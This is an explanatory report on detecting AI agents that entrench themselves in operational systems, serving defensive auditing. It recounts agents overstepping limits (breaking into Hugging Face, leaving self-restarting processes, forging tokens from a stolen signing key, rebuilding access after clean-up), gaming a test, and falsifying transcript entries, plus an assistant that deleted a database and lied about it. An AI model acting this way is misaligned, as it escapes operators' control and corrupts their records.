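# Detecting covert persistence and engineered dependencies created by AI agents in operational systems

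## What it means for an AI agent to entrench itself

An AI agent is a language model that an organisation has given tools, credentials and a task, and that acts over many steps without a person approving each one. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text, and it can write both prose and commands for other software. Companies, utilities and laboratories use agents to repair code, plan maintenance and adjust settings. An agent entrenches itself when its changes make it harder to remove than its task requires.

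That an agent is difficult to remove is, by itself, only weak evidence of entrenchment. Any useful program becomes harder to give up as people build their work around it, and an agent that does its job well will probably become harder to give up than most. Ordinary integration is reliance that grows from an agent's legitimate use, sometimes by plan and sometimes because nobody kept track. A manager who is told that switching off an agent will take three weeks can't tell from this whether the cause is ordinary integration or entrenchment. Entrenchment is defined by the changes an agent makes, so whether the agent intended the result is a separate question that is harder to answer.

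### What an agent can reach

An operational system is the computers, software, accounts and procedures through which an organisation delivers a service. An agent in such a system includes a model and several other parts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists these as external tools and data sources, a memory, a planning routine, and permissions to act on other systems. Some agents can also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and operators do not always see these sub-agents.

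An agent's permissions determine what it can leave behind. Code is the obvious example. If an agent repairs a billing program, somebody must later maintain the repaired program without it. Configuration, the settings that control where each program finds its data and what it may do, draws less attention than code but often matters more, because one changed line can route a service's requests through the agent. Accounts determine which people and programs can log in, and schedules start jobs at fixed times with nobody present. Documentation holds the instructions that staff will follow when they have to manage without the agent, and an error in it can go unnoticed until then. Backups preserve whatever was there at the time, so restoring one can bring back a change that engineers thought they had undone.

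AI developers give their own agents considerable access to internal systems. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's staff used its model Claude Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent for work that included research, model training and security, though without permission to manage access controls. Anthropic still concluded that it could not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of the harmful pathways it examined. A utility would normally give an agent less access than Anthropic did.

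### Baseline, persistence and removal cost

The baseline is the approved record of how a system should be configured. Configuration drift is the gap that develops between the baseline and the live system, for example when an engineer forgets to record a repair, a supplier sends an update, or an agent tidies a settings file. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber security agency wrote with eight partner agencies, advises infrastructure operators to maintain a "known good state" because without one they cannot tell when to restore from a backup.

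Persistence is any arrangement that lets a program or its access survive a restart, a revocation or an attempt at removal. Most persistence is legitimate. An email server, for example, should start again after a power cut. Access usually persists through a machine credential, which is a key, token, certificate or service account that only software uses.

A dependency exists when one component needs another to work. If the program that prints crews' work orders reads them from the agent's output, it depends on the agent, even if no one recorded that. The fallback is the manual procedure, backup system or alternative supplier that staff use when the agent is unavailable.

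Removal cost is the service lost, time spent and money needed to switch an agent off and carry on without it. These come in different units, and adding them up takes a judgement about what, say, an hour without fault dispatch is worth. For any one agent the total splits roughly like this:

removal cost = task cost + reliance cost + excess cost

Switching off an AI agent can cause three kinds of disruption. Task disruption would follow the removal of any agent doing the same job. Reliance disruption comes from people's own habits and choices, such as letting a manual skill lapse. Excess disruption comes from changes the agent made that its task did not need, and only this kind is entrenchment. An organisation can roughly measure the total by switching the agent off for a day and recording the damage. This test does not show how much of the damage belongs to each kind, so somebody also has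 to find out who changed what and whether the task required it.

Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the word more broadly in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, where "systemic entrenchment" is a scale of how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. The scale applies to accidents as well as to systems that work against their operators. One accidental case is "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over years while their staff lose the skills to work without it. Nearly all of the added cost in slow capture would be reliance cost.

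### Two routes to a high removal cost

Sometimes staff revoke an agent's account and stop its process, but a second key still opens the same database, or another copy is running on a machine that nobody checked. In other cases, staff remove the agent completely, but the service stops too because it depends on the agent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes both obstacles in explaining why an off switch may not be enough. Stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or somebody can stop them too. An organisation may also keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find shutdown very hard because it has no workable alternative. The paper is a conceptual analysis of civilisation-scale catastrophes and contains no measurements, but this reasoning also applies to a single company.

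Spare capacity can keep a service running during a shutdown, but extra instances of the process that people are trying to stop make the shutdown harder. An agent's standby copy has both effects. Engineers install standbys for good reasons, and an approved one belongs in the baseline. It should not count as a fallback for the agent's removal, though, because whatever made people distrust the agent probably applies to the copy too.

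An unauthorized instance is a running copy of an agent that no accountable person approved. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term goes back to a 2024 post, *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which used it for any deployment of a model where the safety measures are absent, whether inside the developer's own data centre or on outside machines. METR's definition suits an ordinary operator better because a utility, for example, can check what is running against a list of what it approved, but may have no way to know which of the developer's safeguards apply to a given copy.

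METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and judged that the agents those companies used internally in early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected agents to become able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months.

Anthropic describes two forms that a persistent rogue deployment could take inside its own systems. One is a complete instance with its own accelerator chips, the specialised processors that large models run on. The other is a client, a program with privileged access to a model running elsewhere. A utility that rents its model from a supplier is unlikely to own many accelerator chips, so its staff should expect something closer to the second form, a small program with a working key. Anthropic also thought it at least somewhat plausible that a model would start a rogue deployment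 just to get round a permission or a rate limit while finishing a task.

### Four signs

When an agent's access or copies survive its removal, the traces to look for are unexplained credentials and redundant copies. An unexplained credential is a machine credential that still works but has no known owner or purpose. It can still give the agent access after staff have revoked every credential on the agent's official list. A redundant copy is an instance of the agent, or a stored means of starting one, beyond what the task needs. If staff miss one, the agent may keep running or be restarted.

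When a service fails without the agent, the evidence is in the surrounding systems and procedures. An undocumented dependency exists when a service needs the agent but no diagram or inventory shows this. Staff tend to learn of it when they switch the agent off and something apparently unrelated breaks. An obsolete fallback is a procedure, backup or alternative supplier that is still listed in the records but no longer works. Managers believe they can do without the agent because of it, and may discover otherwise during an emergency.

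All four signs also appear in organisations that have never run an agent. Old keys still work after the projects they served have ended, and emergency manuals go out of date. Dependencies can also form without anyone deciding to create them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent whose permissions the organisation reviews only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions implicitly. A sign is therefore a reason to investigate further, and some investigations will find nothing worse than poor housekeeping.

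### Why the stakes are higher in critical infrastructure

Forcibly removing a misbehaving agent from critical infrastructure can itself interrupt the service, so the people responsible have to weigh the danger of removing it against the danger of leaving it in place. An electricity company that removes an agent this way may lose track of which crews are working on which lines, whereas an online shop may lose an afternoon's sales.

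Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, the programmable devices that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They advise operators to keep an inventory of the AI and the components that rely on it, maintain a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI system in their incident plans. The guidance does not establish how fast manual skills fade or how many operators have a fallback that would work today.

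Gruetzemacher's framework for shutting down AI ranges from responses that disrupt no more than a single data centre to those that shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that the harm from it will be manageable. The same should hold in a utility's control room. A shift manager who has seen the manual procedure work should be quicker to shut an agent down than one who has only read it, and hesitation gives an entrenched agent more time in place.

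*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The paper is concerned with large incidents. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An entrenched agent in one company falls well short of that, but it also makes control more costly to regain.

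### The example of an electricity distributor

As a fictional example, a regional electricity distributor owns the local lines and substations that deliver power to homes and businesses. It runs 400 services, each a program or group of programs with one job, such as storing meter readings. Together, the services use 1,200 machine credentials. The company has named 12 critical functions that it must keep running through any disruption, including fault dispatch, line shutdown planning and the emergency telephone line.

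The distributor uses an agent to decide when transformers are inspected and to edit the settings of programs that planners and crews use every day. The agent cannot open or close switches on the grid, which fits CISA's account that language models typically sit in the business layers of an industrial network, away from the machinery. Even this role arguably goes further than the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise, since they recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, so the case is plausible.

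On day one the agent's legitimate footprint is small, and the company has written it down.

| Item | Whole company | Approved for the agent on day one |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 400 | Reads data from 60; may edit the configuration of 25 of these |
| Machine credentials | 1,200 | 8, each with a named owner and an expiry date |
| Critical functions | 12 | 3 use the agent's output |
| Instances of the agent | 2 | 1 running, 1 on standby |
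| Scheduled jobs that start the agent | 5 | 5 |

The agent runs on the distributor's servers and calls a model that a supplier hosts. The agent cannot issue credentials or widen its own permissions. When it needs new access, it files a request, and an engineer decides. The security team keeps a register of approved agents and keys, and periodically compares it with what is running, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends.

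Each of the three critical functions has a fallback. The four planners who did the scheduling before the agent arrived keep a written procedure and receive a copy of the schedule as a spreadsheet every week. If the company changed its mind on day one, staff would revoke the eight credentials, shut down both instances and cancel the five jobs, which might take an hour. The planners would need a working day to take over the schedule, and maintenance would run more slowly for two weeks, but no customer would lose power. On day one, the difficulty of removing the agent comes entirely from the task it was given.

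Suppose that a year later the planners would need two weeks to take over instead of a day. Perhaps three of the four have left and nobody trained replacements, which is careless but ordinary integration. Or perhaps the agent changed the format of the weekly schedule, for no reason connected with its work, and the spreadsheet no longer opens. Either could cause the same delay, so a manager could not tell which had happened from the new figure alone. With the day-one record as well, the manager could start by finding out who changed the format and when.

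## What AI agents have done so far to keep themselves running

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At both companies, the agents left accounts, keys and programs that would have survived a simple attempt to remove them. This is probably the best-documented case of agents giving themselves lasting, unapproved access, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each published an investigation.

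The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access, and disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, meaning that it rarely gave up on a task. The agents also left behind a good deal of lasting access, which persistence in this sense does not require.

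### Lasting access at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's timeline of the intrusion covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents took 1,135 actions on Friday 10 July, mostly looking around, and 7,677 on Saturday, once they could run their own commands inside the company's systems (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026).

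That Saturday evening the agents gained full control of a node (one machine in a cluster), then set up self-restarting processes on eleven nodes. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, deleting the containers that ran these processes would not have stopped them. About an hour and a half later, according to noze, the agents used a key they had found along the way to enrol a compromised node in Hugging Face's private network. OpenAI reported that they also enrolled a machine that belonged to neither company. Each enrolment gave the agents a route into internal systems that did not depend on the weakness they had first used to get in.

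The agents also copied a private signing key, which a service uses to mark identity tokens as genuine. With it they could issue valid tokens to themselves. A stolen token expires, as trackr.live points out, but a stolen signing key works until every system that checks signatures stops trusting it, and the legitimate issuer has no record of tokens made with it. Staff who revoked every token on record would have thought they had removed the agents' access, but the agents could still have made new tokens.

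The model ran on OpenAI's side throughout and sent instructions to small programs on Hugging Face's machines, so it didn't need a copy of itself there. OpenAI described one of these programs, a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. A defender who looks only for running copies of an AI model would miss such a script, which would probably look much like any other small piece of automation.

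The agents' sandboxes were short-lived, too. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's observation that each sandbox started from scratch, yet the agents rebuilt their tools, recovered their channels and continued. They could do this because their notes, files and stolen keys were stored elsewhere.

The intrusion went deep but did little damage. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. They also used a stolen key to propose a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never entered the product.

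### A clean-up that lasted two days

OpenAI's own systems provide the clearer example of access returning after staff had removed it. The trouble began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run could not complete its task because it needed files from the internet and had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, the server that supplied agents with approved software packages, but found that it could write files there. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the notes and started adding their own, using the server as a message board.

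On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights on this server and created their own user account. Over the next eight days, they installed plugins that let them keep running commands. Their traffic overloaded the server on 4 July. The next day, responders found the account, unauthorized storage areas, the plugins and related configuration changes. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

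Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They report that OpenAI switched to a freshly installed server on 6 July, which erased the old messages, and approved new tests on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages on the new server by a different method. One agent set up a message board that night. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually joined it, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

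The fresh installation removed everything the agents had stored, but not what the model had learned. OpenAI noted that these agents had gone through training while the first message board existed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of that training to 11 June, a month after the first notes appeared. An operator who rents a model can rebuild a server to remove what an agent left there, but it may well come back if the operator then gives the same model the same permissions and the same kind of task.

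On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material and code for forging tokens that earlier agents had left in a part of the server anyone could read. The new agents used them to regain administrator access. Because they could issue new credentials whenever they needed them, they didn't have to keep a program running on the server. It isn't clear whether the earlier agents meant to leave the key for anyone.

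OpenAI's second clean-up was far larger. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and stopped six containers that models had started. They also began rebuilding the whole cluster. By 23 July the company had reports that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July it found one more saved version of the model, which was handling a little traffic, and shut that down too. Nothing suggests that an agent had hidden it. Even with its own hardware and records, OpenAI needed nine days to find everything on its side that had to be shut down, and most companies would start with a worse inventory of their systems.

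### Alerts without a response

Monitoring tools warned both companies of the intrusion, but the weak point at both was the handling of alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credited software that used a language model to sort security signals, and wrote that correlating those signals had exposed the attack. Outside accounts of the company's later timeline disagree about this correlation. According to noze, nobody connected the signals while the attack was running. Both trackr.live and Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (2026) report that the software combined the signals but did not raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team.

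The second account is more convincing because it agrees with Hugging Face's first disclosure and explains one of the fixes the company announced. The busiest part of the attack fell on a weekend, and the fix was to make sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The evidence was also hard to read afterwards, because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain text search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face had the rest but could not read it until its investigators worked out the encoding. They did this with an AI model running on the company's own machines, after the commercial models they tried first had refused to process real attack data.

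Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Even after responders found the administrator-level compromise on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant. The tests did not stop until an alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

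Staff may have found it easy to explain these alerts away because ExploitGym is a test in which agents are supposed to attack software. A company could similarly dismiss an unexpected change made by an agent whose job is to change configurations, because staff already expect it to make changes. OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack almost by accident, when it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in.

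### How far the capability goes

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 other cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published after the July intrusion, gives the same total. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and acted to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

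The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from the reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. That share probably reflects Anthropic's willingness to publish more than it reflects how its models behave. The last two came from companies that asked METR not to name them. METR acknowledged that companies could have had much worse incidents that they didn't report or notice.

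METR found that no agent in its catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some incidents came close in severity to what starting a minimal rogue deployment would take, but making one that could withstand a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond the agents' observed abilities. This agrees with METR's early-2026 judgement that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones.

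The July intrusion gives operators who rely on an agent's own activity record a reason to compare it with a log that the agent cannot write to. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did, and found at least 96 in which the agent had made the record show a false command or result. All the falsifications they found were small tests, and the preparations for them were still visible in the same transcripts. They found no case in which an agent had altered an earlier entry, although many had tried.

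METR's judgement about robustness held up reasonably well. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs, before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI. Activity then fell sharply. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, their reactions were mild. One found that its access had stopped working and decided to wait, and another posted that a credential no longer worked. At OpenAI, agents found new ways to get in within days of the first clean-up in early July, but there is no sign that they did so again after the rebuilding that began on 20 July.

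It is debatable whether this was a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started these agents itself. But they did nearly everything after that without any person's approval, including leaving programs on other people's machines. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot.

Such behaviour will probably be rarer in an electricity distributor's own systems than it was in this test. OpenAI built a new evaluation after the incident and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that its paying customers use. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in them. They also come from the same hacking test, so they don't measure how often an agent would collect spare credentials while scheduling transformer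 inspections.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI described the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating but think most of them were looking for information about how the test was scored rather than the answers.

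Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out what answers the scoring program would accept. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the program would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached improperly. They spent days looking for ways around this check, which did not exist. They could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

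The investigators had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
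| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of the categories is about avoiding shutdown, but this is only weak evidence that the agents weren't trying to keep themselves running, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Better evidence is that several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. Agents whose main aim was to keep running would be unlikely to volunteer for this. One asked for confirmation and was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another had a very large computing budget left and hesitated over giving it up, but concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

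The agents did try to keep the work going without them. The one that founded the main message board passed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. Agents backed up their notes on the board because their environments sometimes reset without warning, and one built a system to record the resets automatically. So an agent can be indifferent to its own shutdown and still help make the overall activity hard to stop. For a defender, a handover file in shared storage may matter as much as a process that restarts.

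The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but the investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people. However, the agent that proposed the change to Hugging Face's code described it as temporary diagnostics. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

These conclusions are tentative for several reasons. The investigators had so much material that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the research model itself. They also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which is the best evidence of motive available here, and few operators would have anything like it. Hugging Face's staff, working from the artefacts, could see stolen keys, self-restarting processes and an innocent-looking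 label on a malicious change, all of which might also have been left by someone trying to stay in their systems for years.

Training offers a partial explanation for the behaviour. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for breaking into parts of their environment that their task did not cover. In one case, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, found no button for it, and gave itself full control of the machine to make the change. Agents probed their environment in this way more often as one training run progressed. A model trained this way might collect access out of something like habit, even when it has no use for it in the task. The investigation's scope did not include how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances.

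## Telling deliberate entrenchment from ordinary integration and shadow IT

Operators usually become suspicious after finding something small, such as a service account with no owner or a second copy of a program that nobody remembers starting. Staff, scripts and hurried projects leave the same traces behind, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often such traces also appear in systems where no agent has entrenched itself.

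### How common the signs are in ordinary systems

Shadow IT is software, accounts or services that staff use without the organisation's approval. When these are AI tools, they are usually called shadow AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) brings together several surveys of it. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 per cent of people who used AI brought their own tools to work. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use. An undisclosed AI program on a company network is therefore probably a tool that an employee is using to save time.

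Organisations also lose track of things they once approved. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) tracked 1.5 million cloud assets of large organisations, starting in January 2020, and found hundreds of government, university and company domains where attackers had taken over abandoned cloud resources. Practitioners interviewed for *Industry Perception of Security Challenges with Identity Access Management Solutions* (2024) named poor management of service accounts and other machine identities among their main problems with cloud access.

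Agents leave things behind too, even when they do their jobs well. *InfraBench* (2026) tested agents on repairing broken infrastructure. They passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the service worked again, but only 38.9 per cent of the checks on whether they had cleaned up. All the clean-up checks came from two tasks, so the second figure isn't a general rate. *RepoClean* (2026) also found that agents sometimes kept obsolete code even when instructed to remove it.

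The clutter may also be growing. Canale and Soulis model the stock of unapproved tools in a company, X, from one month to the next:

X next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × X this month + tools that staff create with agents

Here δ is the share of tools that the company retires or abandons each month, φ is the share of tools that are agents, and σ is the number of tools each agent creates per month. If σφ is larger than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially. Nobody has measured σ, so the model is not evidence that any company is in this position. Still, the possibility is a reason for auditors not to rely on old estimates of how common stray accounts and scripts are.

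None of these sources reports what share of ordinary systems show a particular sign, which is the figure an auditor needs most. The calculation below therefore uses invented figures.

### What one sign is worth

Suppose that an agent has entrenched itself in 1 of every 1,000 systems that agents help to run. This is the prior, the probability of entrenchment before anyone looks. Suppose also that an unexplained credential turns up in 80 per cent of entrenched systems and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability of entrenchment once an auditor has found the credential:

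P(entrenched | sign) = (0.001 × 0.80) ÷ (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.016

If 100 of 100,000 systems are entrenched, and 80 of those have an unexplained credential, as do 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary systems, then about 1.6 per cent of the systems with an unexplained credential are entrenched. An auditor who treated every such credential as entrenchment would be wrong about 98 times in 100.

More signs help a great deal if they are independent, meaning that among entrenched systems, and likewise among ordinary ones, a system with one sign is no more likely to have the others. Each sign in this example is 16 times as common in entrenched systems as in ordinary ones, so each one found multiplies the odds of entrenchment by 16. Three of them raise the odds from 999 to 1 against to about 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 80 per cent. But an auditor who insists on all three will miss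 nearly half of the entrenched systems, since only 51 in 100 show them all.

The prior probability of deliberate entrenchment matters as much as the signs, and nobody knows it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) found 698 incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users did not intend, in more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X. That rate, about 4 in 1,000, would make a poor prior because the posts came from searches for terms connected with scheming, people tend to share conversations that alarmed them, and most scheming has nothing to do with making an agent hard to remove. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, even three independent signs would raise the probability to only about 29 per cent.

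Computer security has faced this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records would still be wrong in about a third of its alarms. If it raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to ignore the alarms long before they became that unreliable. No one had tested this for intrusion alarms, but research on control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half of its warnings are false.

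Axelsson's result also shows that auditors should focus on reducing false alarms. Improving the detection rate barely makes an alarm more trustworthy, because ordinary systems, which produce the false alarms, far outnumber entrenched ones. In the credential example, if the sign appeared in every entrenched system instead of 80 per cent of them, the probability that a flagged system is entrenched would rise only from 1.6 to 2.0 per cent. Cutting the share of ordinary systems that show the sign from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise that probability to nearly 14 per cent. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. An operator who recorded the cause of every false alarm would eventually also have a measured rate to replace the invented 5 per cent.

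### Why signs come in clusters

In practice, the signs are rarely independent. A team that doesn't record its keys probably doesn't record its spare copies or dependencies either. Suppose that one ordinary system in ten is badly kept and shows each sign 41 per cent of the time, while the rest show each sign 1 per cent of the time. The average is still 5 per cent, but three signs appear together in ordinary systems far more often than they would if the signs were independent.

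| Signs found | Entrenched systems with all of them (of 100) | Ordinary systems, if independent (of 99,900) | Probability of entrenchment | Ordinary systems, if clustered (of 99,900) | Probability of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 64 | 250 | 20% | 1,688 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 51 | 12 | 80% | 689 | 6.9% |

With this modest amount of clustering, the same three signs give a probability of 7 per cent instead of 80. An auditor can correct for some of this clustering by checking other systems the same team maintains without an agent. If those are just as untidy, the team's habits are enough to explain the signs.

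Several signs can also appear together because one change produced them all. An engineer who sets up a backup process in a hurry may create a spare copy of a program, a key for it to use and an undocumented scheduled job. Because these signs come from one decision, they should count as one piece of evidence.

### Published indicator frameworks

Several groups have published lists of warning signs that an AI system is escaping control. The most formal is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The paper uses a method that US intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to warn of attacks. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized resource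 acquisition, goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing the wrong objective) and drift in the model's behaviour.

Warning levels run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has fundamentally failed). Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. The description of Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

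Counting indicators runs into the clustering problem. In a 2025 example from the framework, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its user that the data couldn't be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. But the definitions of these categories overlap, and concealing an error can fall under all three, so applying all three labels adds little to the fact that the assistant covered up a mistake.

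The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the framework to the Hugging Face intrusion and to incidents reported by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and rated them all at Level 2. In the British case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The paper found three indicators in that one case, which on a literal reading meets one of the conditions for Level 4. The framework doesn't make clear whether an incident must meet all the conditions for a level. The levels help officials and engineers discuss the same thing, but two auditors could easily rate the same case differently.

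The framework also covers entrenchment only partly. Its indicators for self-preservation and unauthorized resource acquisition would cover spare copies and keys, but none describes an agent that makes other services depend on it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a closer scenario, institutional compromise, in which an approved agent pursues its assigned targets too far and the institution adapts to its outputs until the agent becomes hard to override. Everyone knows which system is responsible, but it is difficult to recognise that its behaviour has become a problem. The paper lists 12 observable traces of AI systems operating outside control, based on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, but nobody has tested the list on confirmed cases.

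### Six features, tested on a backup process

Suppose the electricity distributor's security team finds a small program that the agent added. Every few minutes, the program checks whether the inspection schedule is up to date and, if it isn't, starts another copy of the agent. Nobody approved the program, and the agent never mentioned it. It might be entrenchment or something a conscientious engineer would add for reliability.

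An auditor has to look at the circumstances around a program to tell whether it was meant to entrench an agent, because the program's behaviour will not settle the question. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they act in the same way but differ in identity, for example because one calls an AI model and the other an ordinary web service. A detector that uses only behaviour must treat both alike, and two simple rules of this kind flagged every harmless twin in their tests. Similarly, a backup process written for reliability could have exactly the same code as one written to keep an agent in place.

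An auditor can ask whether the task needed the change, meaning whether any other program doing the same job would have needed it. The backup process looks unnecessary by this test, because the distributor already had an approved standby. Under the definition used so far, entrenchment always involves a change that the task did not need, so a needed change is not entrenchment. An unneeded change is only weak evidence of deliberate entrenchment, because agents often overreach by mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and 42 per cent of them involved harm outside the project concerned. One agent removed an entire set of programming tools while trying to fix a missing header.

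The three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues consulted on behaviour considered excessive thoroughness one of the best signs of an autonomous AI. But they were comparing AI systems with human attackers, so an operator who already knows that an agent made a change learns little from seeing that the change is excessive.

**Whether it serves the agent's continuation.** If the distributor replaced its agent with another supplier's or with planners, a backup that saved the schedule as a spreadsheet would still be useful, but one that only restarts this agent would not. This is probably the most informative of the six features because it bears directly on how hard the agent would be to remove. However, the approved standby also serves the agent's continuation, and other work can appear to do so when it doesn't. In one *RepoClean* task, an agent running a DeepSeek model kept an obsolete method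 for saving an object's state and added another for restoring it. Out of context, this might look like preparation for surviving a restart, but the state belonged to an object in the code the agent was editing, not to the agent.

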